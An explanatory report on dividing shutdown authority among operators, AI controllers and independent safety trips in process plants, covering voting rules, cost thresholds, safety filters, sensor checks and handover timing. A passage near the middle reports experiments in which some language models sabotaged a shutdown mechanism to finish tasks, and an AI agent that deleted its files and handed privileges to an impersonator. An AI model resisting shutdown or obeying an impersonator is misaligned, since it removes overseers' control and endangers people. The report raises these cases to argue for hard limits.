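Shared failures remove most of the apparent benefit of voting. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement has about 520 times fewer false trips than one sensor if all failures are independent, but only about ten times fewer if a tenth of them are shared. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of protective systems in nuclear plants, found that common-cause hardware failures were the main concern in redundant analogue systems. Using different kinds of equipment reduces the problem but, according to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), never eliminates it.

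Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give a rule that explains the pattern. An arrangement that needs k of n sensors to trip can lose n − k of them and still respond to a real hazard, and it can receive k − 1 false signals without tripping. With two sensors, tripping on either signal tolerates one failed sensor but no false signals, while requiring both signals tolerates one false signal but no failed sensors. The same limit applies to an operator and an AI, because no voting rule for two parties can tolerate both one missed hazard and one false alarm. A third vote makes this possible.

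Suppose the plant adds an independent level switch that misses 5% of hazards and gives a false signal 2% of the time. If any two of the operator, the AI and the switch can stop the plant, they miss 0.64% of hazards and stop falsely in 0.08% of cases. Both rates are lower than the AI's alone. A second AI trained on the same data would be much less useful than the switch as a third vote.

A majority vote can be more or less reliable than its individual members. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026), a survey of fault-tolerant computing, gives the reliability of a two-out-of-three majority as 3R² − 2R³, where R is the reliability of each member. If each member is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

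The plant also needs a rule for a missing vote. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook, explains that when one of three units fails, a 2oo3 system becomes either 1oo2 or 2oo2, depending on how the unit failed. Similarly, if an operator switches off the AI, the voting system could count the AI's missing vote as a vote to stop, so that either of the remaining two voters could stop the plant, or as a vote to keep running, so that both would have to agree to stop it.

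Railways settled a similar question long ago. Crews warned approaching trains with detonators, small explosive charges on the rail. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez quotes, drivers had to treat the absence of any signal after the explosion as a danger signal.

### A level sensor and a sight glass disagree

Voting rules count each signal as a yes or no. One disagreement shows why the right decision also depends on how reliable the signals are and how serious a mistake would be.

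Suppose the separator's level sensor reads high while the sight glass on the vessel shows a normal level. The AI uses the sensor and wants to stop the plant. The operator has looked at the glass, thinks the sensor is faulty, and wants to keep running. These illustrative figures describe the two instruments:

| | Level really high | Level normal |
|---|---|---|
| How often this is the case | 1% | 99% |
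| Sensor reads high | 99% | 2% |
| Sight glass shows normal | 5% | 98% |

In 100,000 checks, the level is actually high 1,000 times. The sensor reads high in 990 of these, and the glass wrongly shows a normal level in about 50 of the 990. In the other 99,000 checks, the level is normal. The sensor wrongly reads high in 1,980 of them, and the glass correctly shows normal in about 1,940 of those. So the sensor reads high while the glass shows normal in about 1,990 checks, and the level is actually high in about 50 of them, or 2.5%.

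The operator is right about the sensor 97.5% of the time. But that doesn't settle whether to stop the plant. Let p be the chance that the level is high, and assume that a high level causes an accident unless somebody stops the plant. The expected cost of running on is p times the cost of the accident, while the cost of stopping is one shutdown, whether or not the level is high. Stopping is therefore cheaper whenever:

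p > cost of a shutdown / cost of an accident

If an accident is 500 times as bad as a shutdown, the threshold for stopping is 1/500, or 0.2%. The chance of a high level is 2.4%, so the plant should stop even though the operator is probably right about the sensor. If an accident is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 5% and the plant should keep running.

The same calculation works for every combination of readings:

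| Sensor | Sight glass | Chance the level is high | Accident costs 500 shutdowns | Accident costs 20 shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 96% | Stop | Stop |
| High | Normal | 2.5% | Stop | Run |
| Normal | High | 0.5% | Stop | Run |
| Normal | Normal | 0.0005% | Run | Run |

With these numbers, the "either" rule is right for the costlier accident and the "both" rule for the less costly one. A plant could sensibly use different rules for different vessels, even with the same operator, AI and instruments.

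A November 2014 accident at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, shows the danger of acting on the most familiar explanation. Perez quotes the CSB's finding that staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a common, long-standing problem with liquid that they believed to be mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and the release killed four workers. The staff's explanation may well have been right for most earlier alarms of this kind, but even a small chance that it was wrong could have justified treating the alarm as dangerous.

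The 2.5% depends heavily on the starting assumption about how often the level is high. If it were high in fewer than about 0.08% of checks, the same two readings would leave the chance of a high level below 0.2%, and the plant should keep running. The calculation also assumes that the sensor and the glass fail independently. If both connect to the vessel through the same pipe, a blockage could affect them together, and the normal reading on the glass would be weaker evidence that the level is normal.

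An independent trip behind the operator and the AI changes the answer more. Suppose it works 99% of the time and stops the plant at the cost of an ordinary shutdown. If nobody acts on a high level, the average cost is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500, or about six shutdowns. The threshold for stopping rises from 0.2% to about 17%, so at 2.5% the plant should keep running while somebody checks the sensor.

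The plant can use this higher threshold only if the trip has its own working sensor. It must also count the extra demands on the trip, because in about one in 40 decisions to keep running, the level will really be high and the trip will have to act. Without an independent trip, as at the poultry plant in Gainesville, the 0.2% threshold applies.

### What does a false stop cost?

IEC 61511 requires a plant to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. According to Ye, safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on failures to trip. Ye argues that they should take it seriously because false trips interrupt production, create a risk of mistakes during the restart, and reduce operators' trust.

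Production costs alone can change which rule is best. Suppose the operator and the AI assess 1,000 odd-looking situations, of which 10 are real hazards. This table counts every stop as one shutdown and every missed hazard as an accident, using the earlier miss and false-stop rates:

| Rule | Needed stops | False stops | Missed hazards | Total cost if an accident costs 500 shutdowns | Total cost if it costs 20 |
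|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decides | 9.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 519 | 39 |
| AI decides | 9.9 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 80 | 32 |
| Either may stop | 10.0 | 29.5 | 0.01 | 44 | 40 |
| Both must agree | 8.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 554 | 31 |
| Any two of operator, AI and level switch | 9.9 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 43 | 12 |

When accidents are very costly, "either" is the cheapest of the four two-party rules, and adding the level switch costs about the same. When accidents are not very costly, "either" is the most expensive of the four, and adding the level switch costs far less than any of them. A company arguing over whether the operator or the AI should have the last word may therefore get more safety for its money by adding a third source of information.

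**Bypasses.** Under "either", about three stops in four are false. Ye warns that frequent false trips lead people to bypass the safety function, and Lundteigen and Rausand list loss of confidence as another consequence. This is plausible, but neither source gives data on how often it happens. The bypass at Illiopolis was not an example, because the interlock was working correctly and had not caused repeated false trips.

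If false trips do lead to bypasses, even occasional ones would matter. Suppose staff disabled the AI's power to stop the plant a tenth of the time. The operator would be on their own during those periods, and the share of hazards missed under the "either" rule would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This is a good reason to reduce false stops, for example with better sensors or a third vote, but a poor reason to require both parties to agree, because that rule misses 10.9% of hazards even without bypasses.

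A false stop also exposes the plant to another start-up. In a digest of its investigations, CSB describes start-ups and shutdowns as significantly more hazardous than normal operation. It cites a finding by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that most process safety incidents happen during start-up. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) warns that plants are particularly vulnerable during start-up.

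The published incident figures do not fit together well. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* reports that incidents are five times more likely during start-up than in normal operation. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. If the first figure means five times as likely per hour, start-ups would have to take up a sixth of a plant's time to account for half of all incidents, but the CSB describes them as a small part of a plant's life.

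None of these figures separates planned start-ups from restarts after a false trip. They support counting restart risk as a downside of a false stop, but they aren't enough to estimate how large that risk is.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Some stops are dangerous even before the restart. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a separator, where falsely closing an outlet valve can create a hazard. IEC 61508 nevertheless classifies a false trip as a "safe failure", so an analyst who takes that label literally could leave this danger out of the calculation.

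The stopping threshold can include it. Let r be the chance that the shutdown causes an accident as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The plant should then stop if:

p > cost of a shutdown / cost of an accident + r

In the separator example, with the accident at 500 times the cost of a shutdown and no independent trip, an r of 0.1% raises the threshold from 0.2% to 0.3%. The plant should still stop at 2.5%, and should keep running only if r is above about 2.3%. Some danger in shutting down is therefore not enough to justify preventing a shutdown. Somebody also has to estimate that danger and compare it with the danger of continuing.

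Stopping equipment can be dangerous when its operation keeps something else safe. Perez describes how, in July 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a locomotive that had caught fire on a parked oil train, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, and the engineer had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train without that air. The air leaked away and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

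A staged shutdown reduces this kind of risk, which makes it safer to give more people, or an AI, the power to start one. Passenger alarms on trains work in a similar way. On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

The person who raises the alarm needs to know that somebody has received it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An operator who asks for a staged shutdown and sees nothing happen might likewise close a valve by hand and disrupt the sequence.

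### Does an AI need value judgement to outrank people?

Engineers let relief valves and simple trips act against the operator's wishes, though neither has any value judgement about human life. People made that judgement when they chose the pressure or level at which the equipment acts. Wen argues that it "would be a disaster" for AI to dominate a control system because it lacks the same judgement. In the disagreement over the sight glass, a person has to choose whether an accident counts as 500 shutdowns or 20, but a machine can apply that number.

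The argument is stronger when the stakes change after the designers have chosen the limit. Suppose an accident at a remote vessel is normally as bad as 20 shutdowns, but today a maintenance crew is working beside it. The operator knows about the crew, but the AI may not. The operator should be able to stop the plant at a 2.5% chance of a high level even if the AI would keep it running until 5%, and the "either" rule allows this.

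The operator could also know a reason not to stop. For example, the AI might try to shut down a boiler whose steam drives the cooling pump on a nearby reactor. This is the best case for letting an operator hold off an AI's stop. It is a much weaker case for letting the operator cancel an independent trip, because the trip's designers should have considered the cooling pump when they set its limit. But an operator who only wants to protect production can give a similar reason, and nobody may have time to check it.

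Ranking the AI below people also leaves it unable to resist sabotage by a person, as Wen acknowledges. Wen suggests that a human third party could quickly settle conflicts between operators and AI. A supervisor might help if the vessel takes an hour to fill. In a faster emergency, the plant still needs a rule for what happens while the supervisor decides, and that rule may determine the outcome.

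Under the "either" rule, someone who takes control of the AI can stop the plant repeatedly but can't prevent the operator from stopping it. The same limit applies to an operator who turns against the company, because the AI can still stop the plant. Under "both", either saboteur could block every stop. Repeated false stops are still harmful, so the plant needs to verify the source of remote stop commands. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A button in a locked control room is less vulnerable to this kind of impersonation.

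Experiments with language models give another reason not to let an AI prevent a stop. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

In these trials the researchers were trying to shut down the AI itself, not a plant, and Perez cautions that such experiments are stylised and that models often suspect a test. An AI that can only set two valves, as at Yokkaichi, cannot interfere in a similar way. But an owner who gives a language-model agent wide access to a control room should use wiring and permissions to make interference with the shutdown system impossible, rather than rely on an instruction to leave it alone.

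### Does accountability require a human decision?

Another argument for giving the operator the last word is that somebody must answer for the result. If an AI stops a plant without good reason, or fails to stop it before an explosion, nobody can discipline or prosecute the AI.

But naming a person as the decision-maker doesn't ensure that the person has real control. Perez uses the term "liability sponge", which he traces to Elish and Hwang, for somebody who takes the blame for an automated system without being able to control it. An operator with 30 seconds to judge 13 valve movements could easily become one. Perez also cites Green's review of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that these policies make the algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform.

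People can be held accountable even when no one makes a decision at the moment of danger. A trip activates automatically, but people choose its limit, install it, test it and approve its bypasses. At Buncefield, investigators traced the failure of the high-level switch to a missing padlock and to the contractors who had not fitted it. A company can likewise record who approved an AI model, its limits and each later change.

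Accountability is a better reason to require that a human make any decision to prevent a stop. A person who bypasses a trip can sign for the bypass, give a reason and set an end time. If an AI bypassed the trip, the company might find out only after an accident, and the people who built, approved and supervised the AI could blame one another.

Blame also affects how readily operators use their authority. In the separator example, the company's threshold for stopping is a 0.2% chance of an accident. An operator who expects trouble for every false stop may treat each one as a twentieth as bad as an accident, and so wait until the chance reaches 5%. When the sensor reads high and the glass shows normal, that operator will keep the plant running, even though the company's threshold calls for a stop. If the company wants a stop then, it has to accept that about 39 out of 40 such stops will be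 unnecessary, and it can't punish the operators who make them.

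## How can authority be divided and handed over in an emergency?

An operator who has only a false reading to go on, or only two minutes to act, may make the wrong decision even if the company has promised not to punish unnecessary stops. Engineers can limit what the AI can do, improve the information available to both the operator and the AI, and decide in advance who acts when time is short.

### A simple controller at the edge of the AI's limits

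Under runtime assurance, an AI moves a valve freely within fixed limits, and a simpler controller takes over at the edge. The part that checks the AI's commands and replaces the unsafe ones is a safety filter. On the separator's outlet valve, a common design works like this:

1. The AI proposes a valve setting.
2. The filter predicts the level if the valve takes that setting for one step and the backup controller then takes over.
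3. If the backup could still keep the level in the safe range, the filter passes the AI's command to the valve.
4. If it could not, the backup sets the valve instead.

The engineer has to leave the backup enough room to work:

switching level = trip level + fastest fall in level × time the backup needs + sensor error

Suppose the low-level trip is at 0.20 m, the level can fall by 5 mm a second, the backup needs 10 seconds to close the valve, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.03 m. The backup must then take over at 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.28 m. If the sensor instead reads 0.10 m too high, the backup takes over when the real level is 0.18 m, which is below the trip limit. A safety filter that shares the AI's sensor therefore cannot replace a trip that has its own sensor.

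The method also needs a backup that works from every state in which it might take over. Closing the outlet stops the separator from emptying, but the inlet must also close before the vessel overfills. A reactor that produces its own heat is harder to protect, because its cooling may be too weak to bring it back from some temperatures, and the engineer may not know exactly which. Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, describe building such filters for general nonlinear systems, with limited controls and uncertain behaviour, as an open problem. Their filter also steers the system back to a chosen safe region after avoiding the danger.

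*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs and identifies a shared weakness, which is that each filter judges the main controller's command only by what would happen if the backup took over next. Suppose the AI expects a surge of liquid from the wells and lowers the level in the vessel to make room for it. The filter may stop the AI from going below 0.28 m because the backup could not recover from a lower level, even though the surge would have refilled the vessel.

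*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests safety filters in simulation, including on four connected water tanks that resemble a small process plant. The researchers added random errors to an ordinary controller's commands and compared four arrangements: no filter, a filter that uses a model of the process, and two learned filters. They ran each configuration 100 times and measured how often the system broke its limits and how much the filter changed the commands. The second measure matters because a filter that never lets the valve move may break no limits but is useless for control. Even 100 runs without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3% per run, and a 3% rate is far too high for a plant to rely on the filter alone.

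### Checking the sensors before anyone acts

A safety filter with a false reading protects the wrong limit, so the plant should check the reading before the AI or the operator acts on it. The comparison of flows that would have exposed the false level at Texas City works for any closed vessel:

change in level × cross-section = (inflow − outflow) × time

Suppose about 10 litres a second flow into and out of a separator with a cross-section of 1 m², and each flow meter has an uncertainty of 1%. The difference between the flows then has an uncertainty of about 0.14 litres a second, or 0.14 mm of level a second. An alarm set at three times that value would sound when the rate of level change measured by the level sensor differed from the rate calculated from the flow meters by more than 0.42 mm a second. It would detect a fault like the one in Wen's Case 3, in which the transmitter's reading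 and the real level diverged by about 0.6 mm a second.

A drift of 1 mm a minute is 25 times too slow to trigger this alarm. Comparing the readings over a longer period doesn't help, because the flow meters' errors also add up and can reach half a metre of level in an hour. Only another level measurement can catch such a drift.

The balance also doesn't show which instrument is faulty. The level sensor or either flow meter could be wrong, or all three could be right and the vessel leaking. Voting between several sensors can help with a single bad instrument, but not with a leak.

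A reactor needs an energy balance as well. Suppose the feed should release 184 kW of heat as it reacts. Cooling water flows at 2 kg a second and warms by 10 °C, so it removes about 84 kW. The other 100 kW must stay in the reactor. If the contents need 3,000 kJ to warm by 1 °C, the temperature should rise by 2 °C a minute.

If the temperature reading does not change, the sensor may be stuck. But the feed may also have stopped reacting, in which case unreacted material is building up and could release all its heat later. An operator can see that the feed should stop without knowing which explanation is right.

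On the separator, the plant can gain time by matching the outflow to the inflow, so that neither the AI nor the operator acts on the disputed level. With the flow meters described above, the real level would probably drift by no more than 0.42 mm a second. At that rate it would take about four minutes to move 10 cm, which may be long enough for someone to look at the vessel.

Wen builds a similar check into the procedure for resolving a conflict. After an alarm, the operator compares the controller's reading with a separate observation and tries to repair the fault before contesting control of the valve. Possible repairs include restoring power, correcting the wiring, recalibrating the sensor, flushing out dirt and replacing the instrument. Once the operator has confirmed a sensor fault, Wen wants the operator to have clear priority and to be able to switch to manual control by following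 a simple procedure.

### A measurement reserved for the operator

The operator can make this check only with an instrument unaffected by the controller's fault. Wen's separator has one, a tubular gauge that the controller does not read. In a real plant, the operator's instrument should also have its own connection to the vessel and a display that does not depend on the AI's computer.

Reserving a sensor for the operator makes the AI less accurate. Suppose the vessel has two level sensors and one starts to read 10 cm too high. An AI that averages them is wrong by 5 cm, while an AI that uses only the faulty one is wrong by 10 cm. But the operator can detect the larger error more easily, because the working sensor differs from the AI's estimate by 10 cm instead of 5 cm. Reserving a sensor makes most sense when the operator has time to compare the readings. In a faster process, it may be better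 to give the AI both sensors and leave the independent measurement to the trip.

A reserved sensor also helps against sabotage. In one of Wen's simulated attacks on the separator, a hacker sends the controller false level readings that look normal. The operator discovers the problem only by noticing that the actual level is low. If the operator's screen had used the same compromised signal, the operator would have seen a normal level too.

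The operator's instrument protects the plant only if somebody reads it. An unreadable sight glass, like the one at Texas City, gives the operator no advantage over the AI, so staff need to inspect the operator's instrument as regularly as the controller's.

### How much time does the operator have?

Suppose a reactor's alarm sounds 60 °C below the temperature at which a runaway reaction begins. The operator has 30 minutes if the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, but only 6 minutes if it rises by 10 °C a minute. An operator who needs 10 minutes to understand the situation can keep the authority to decide only in the slower case.

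The shutdown takes time too, so the operator should keep the decision only while:

time to runaway > time the operator needs + time the shutdown needs

These figures assume a steady rise, but chemical reactions speed up as they get hotter. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C. If the cooling removes little of the heat, a rise that starts at 2 °C a minute then covers the 60 °C in:

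t = 10 / (2 × ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁶) ≈ 7.1 minutes

The first 10 °C take about 3.6 minutes and the last 10 °C take about 7 seconds. The table assumes a shutdown sequence that takes three minutes:

| | Steady 2 °C a minute | Steady 10 °C a minute | 2 °C a minute at first, doubling every 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to runaway | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time left to decide | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
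| Operator who needs 10 minutes | Can decide | Too late | Too late |

In both the first and last cases, the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute when the alarm sounds. A program that divides the remaining temperature margin by this rate would give the operator 30 minutes in both cases, which would be wrong by 23 minutes in one of them. The engineer therefore needs a model of the reaction, or a cautious assumption, to set the time limit.

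### Assigning authority by time

Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that neither people nor computers should always have the last word. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a certain speed, known as V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the warning, understand it, decide and begin to stop.

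Inagaki's mathematical model accounts for false warnings, for a pilot who misunderstands the situation or hesitates, and for the cost of a wrong or late decision. He compared the expected losses and concluded that the pilot should make the decision when the aircraft is well below V1, but the computer should make it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

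The aircraft differs from most plants because aborting and continuing can both be disastrous. On the separator, stopping is usually the safer choice, so an AI needs only the authority to start the prepared shutdown when the deadline is close.

The degree of authority can vary too. Engineers often use a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978, to which Inagaki and colleagues later added a level 6.5. Applied to an AI that detects a dangerous temperature rise, the middle of the scale looks like this:

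| Level | What the AI does | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Recommends a shutdown | The plant keeps running |
| 5 | Starts the shutdown if the operator approves | The plant keeps running |
| 6 | Starts the shutdown unless the operator vetoes it within a set time | The plant stops after the delay |
| 6.5 | Announces the shutdown and starts it at once | The plant stops at once |
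| 7 | Starts the shutdown and then informs the operator | The plant stops at once |

Level 6, with a veto period of ten minutes or more, suits the steady rise of 2 °C a minute. At 10 °C a minute, the operator could not make an informed veto in the three minutes available, so level 6.5 is better. Level 6 lets the operator prevent a stop. This power should apply only to the AI's precautionary shutdown and never to the independent trip.

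Inagaki reports a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 when a tube bursts in a nuclear plant's steam generator, for tasks such as closing off the coolant in one pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. A plant may therefore have to choose between finishing sooner and reducing the operator's mental load.

Authority should not move back and forth. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted people's performance. On the reactor, a noisy temperature signal could cause the same problem by repeatedly crossing the time limit. Once the automatic system has authority to start the shutdown, it should keep that authority until the reactor is safe.

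The transfer also should not depend on the operator asking for help. Inagaki cites another study in which tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation when they were supposed to.

### When the request to take over never comes

An AI that warns the operator and waits can leave the plant worse off than one that gives no warnings. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 20 students in a driving simulator. The simulated car followed the one ahead automatically but could not brake hard enough in an emergency, so the driver had to take over.

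| Situation | Average time before the driver braked |
|---|---|
| No alert system | 1.62 seconds |
| After a series of correct alerts | 1.29 seconds |
| First missed alert | 2.63 seconds |

The alerts saved the student drivers a third of a second when they worked, but delayed them by a full second when one failed to appear. For half of the students, the alert failed again in the next trial. This group braked after 1.73 seconds, down from 3.25 seconds the first time, so the first failure had made them more careful. But the students' ratings of the alerts soon recovered, and the researchers concluded that drivers' caution may not last and that cars need a technical backup.

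The experiment measured students' reactions over a second or two, so it is a poor guide to how an operator diagnoses a reactor over ten minutes. It does show how quickly people come to rely on a warning. The researchers propose designs in which the car brakes by itself, either if the driver has not responded within two seconds or at the same moment as it gives the alert.

Neither design helps if the system does not detect the emergency. SIP-adus, a Japanese programme on automated driving, distinguishes a sensor that has failed completely from one that supplies wrong data. In the first case the system can still ask the driver to take over, but in the second it may not be able to. In a reactor, an alarm with its own temperature sensor should therefore start the countdown for the operator's decision, so that a fault in the AI's reading cannot delay it.

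### Can a model or a third person settle the disagreement?

Wen and Khan propose a more general method, adapted from the ways people resolve conflicts with one another. They use a mathematical model to measure the risk of conflict and find the strategy that minimises it. They want AI to respond better to the operator's input in real time.

Splitting the difference, as two people might over a price, can fail when an operator and a controller disagree about the level in a vessel. In Wen's Case 3, just before the valve broke, the transmitter read 0.72 m and the operator's gauge showed 0.42 m. The midpoint, 0.57 m, is above the target of 0.50 m, so a controller that accepted it would keep cutting the inflow to a vessel whose level was already too low. Reducing the disagreement makes the plant safer only if it brings both estimates closer to the real level.

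Wen also suggests a rule for deciding whether a conflict comes from a fault or a cyberattack. The operator first tries to repair the sensor or controller, but treats the problem as an attack if the conflict risk exceeds half its maximum. In a simulated attack with false sensor data, the risk was about 1.52, above the threshold of 1.34. But the risk was also 1.52 in Wen's simulation of a logic error, where the controller was badly tuned. An operator following the rule would treat both as attacks, although retuning the controller would fix the logic error.

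During an attack, Wen recommends isolating the affected part of the network and keeping the main process stable. He considers an immediate shutdown unwise because it would itself count as an incident. This argument is weak when a vessel is close to its limit. If the attacker can falsify the readings that the operator needs, a staged shutdown through a separate safety system may be less dangerous than keeping the plant running.

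The time available also determines whether the third person that Wen proposes could settle a conflict. Suppose the operator spends 10 minutes on the problem before calling a supervisor, who needs another 10 to answer, understand and decide. At a steady 2 °C a minute, that takes 20 of the 27 minutes available, which leaves little room for delay. At 10 °C a minute, the time to decide runs out before the operator has made the call.

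In Case 3, the valve on Wen's separator broke 440 seconds after the alarm. If the operator had first spent 300 seconds looking for the fault, as in Case 2, the third person would have had 140 seconds to answer the phone, hear the evidence and give an order.

A third person who settles disagreements between the operator and the AI also needs information the operator doesn't have. A supervisor looking at the same screen may share the operator's mistake, whereas a field operator beside the vessel can read the gauge. While the third person decides, the operator or the AI should still be able to start the shutdown, so that the plant would at worst lose some production if the decision came late.

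### Showing who is in control

In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilot and autopilot worked against each other. According to Inagaki, the pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew it was in this mode but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it, and kept trying to descend. The autopilot treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb.

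Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, France, its pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was following a command to descend at 3,300 feet a minute, which was much steeper. The pilots did not notice the conflict, although the cockpit displays contained clues to it.

Inagaki therefore wants displays to show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. For a car's cruise control, he recommends that designers list every combination of the vehicle the system is following and the vehicle the driver thinks it is following, then work out which combinations could end in a collision. An engineer could do the same for a separator. If the AI has switched level sensors and the operator has not noticed, the operator may repair the wrong one.

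A useful display would show who or what controls each valve, which reading it uses, its target, and how long the operator has to decide. Inagaki suggested that cockpits display "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which means "abort" before the takeoff decision speed (V1) but "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. However, in experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority between the person and the computer did. In a plant, "Start shutdown within 3 minutes" is more useful than "High temperature", but an operator who needs ten minutes to check it will still act too late.

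### Handing over the valve

When control passes from the AI to an ordinary controller, valve positions should not change abruptly. Suppose the AI has left a separator's outlet valve 60% open, while the idle controller has calculated a setting of 35%. Switching over would immediately close the valve by 25 percentage points and could disrupt equipment downstream.

Engineers avoid this by making the idle controller follow the actual valve position, which they call bumpless transfer. A typical controller adds one term for the present error to another, the integral term, that builds up over time:

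valve setting = integral term + gain × error

If the level is 5 cm above the target and the gain is 2 percentage points per centimetre, the error contributes 10 points. The controller should therefore start with an integral term of 50, so that its first command is also 60%. The operator's setting likewise starts at 60% in a handover to manual control.

Bumpless transfer keeps the valve where the AI left it when the operator takes over, even if that position is wrong. If the AI has nearly emptied the vessel, for example, the valve needs to close quickly. The plant should therefore use bumpless transfer for routine changes and a prepared valve position for emergencies. The operator should know in advance which one each button selects.

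The operator may also need to bypass a protective function after taking over, for example to replace a faulty sensor. Existing rules require compensating measures, and the control system can help enforce them by recording who requested the bypass, why, and when it ends. Suppose a trip has a failure probability of 0.01 when it is not bypassed. One eight-hour bypass in a year raises the average for that year to about 0.011, but a bypass forgotten for 30 days raises it to about 0.09.

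Ending the bypass automatically prevents this, but restoring a trip while its sensor is still broken could shut down a healthy plant. The system should warn the operator before the bypass ends and require a second person to approve any extension. The AI should have no power to start or extend a bypass.

### Drills without the AI

The time budget depends on how long an operator needs to take over. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic management, warns that taking over in a stressful situation may take longer than handling it manually from the start. The person has to understand both the situation and what the automation has been doing about it. A drill in which the operator runs the column by hand from the beginning of the shift therefore doesn't measure how long a takeover takes.

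A better drill starts with the AI in control, introduces a fault without warning, and measures how long the operator takes to choose the right action. In some runs the AI should ask for help. In others it should keep acting confidently on a false reading, so that the operator has to notice the problem unaided. Most of these drills should take place on a simulator, but operators should also run the real plant manually some of the time, in calm conditions, to limit their loss of skill.

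The drills should also include cases in which the automatic system takes the decision away from the operator. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) points out that people may not accept such a system even where safety requires it. Operators who first experience it in a real emergency may try to resist it.

Engineers need many drills before they can rely on a takeover time such as 10 minutes. If operators finish 20 independent drills within that time, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of takeovers would take longer. They would need 59 successful drills in a row to bring that share below 5%. Until then, a cautious engineer would set a longer takeover time for the operator and let the automatic shutdown start earlier.
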